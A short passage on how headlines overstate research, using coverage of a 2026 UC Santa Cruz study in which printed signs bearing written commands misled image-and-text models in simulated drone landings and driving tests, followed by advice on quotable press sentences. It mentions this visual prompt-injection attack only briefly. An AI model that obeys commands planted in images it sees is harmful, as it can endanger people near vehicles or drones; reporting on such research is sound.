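Sometimes a headline omits test conditions that the article reports. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz used signs with written commands to mislead models that process both images and text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* has a headline about a car steering towards pedestrians, but the article describes simulated drone landings and tests on a driving model. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* says near the start that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

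A research team can't control headlines, but it can give its press office a sentence that includes the failed attacks and is short enough for reporters to quote in full. For the study of four cars, it might read: "One of four cars missed two of six altered stop signs in slow daytime drives, and none missed an altered speed-limit sign."
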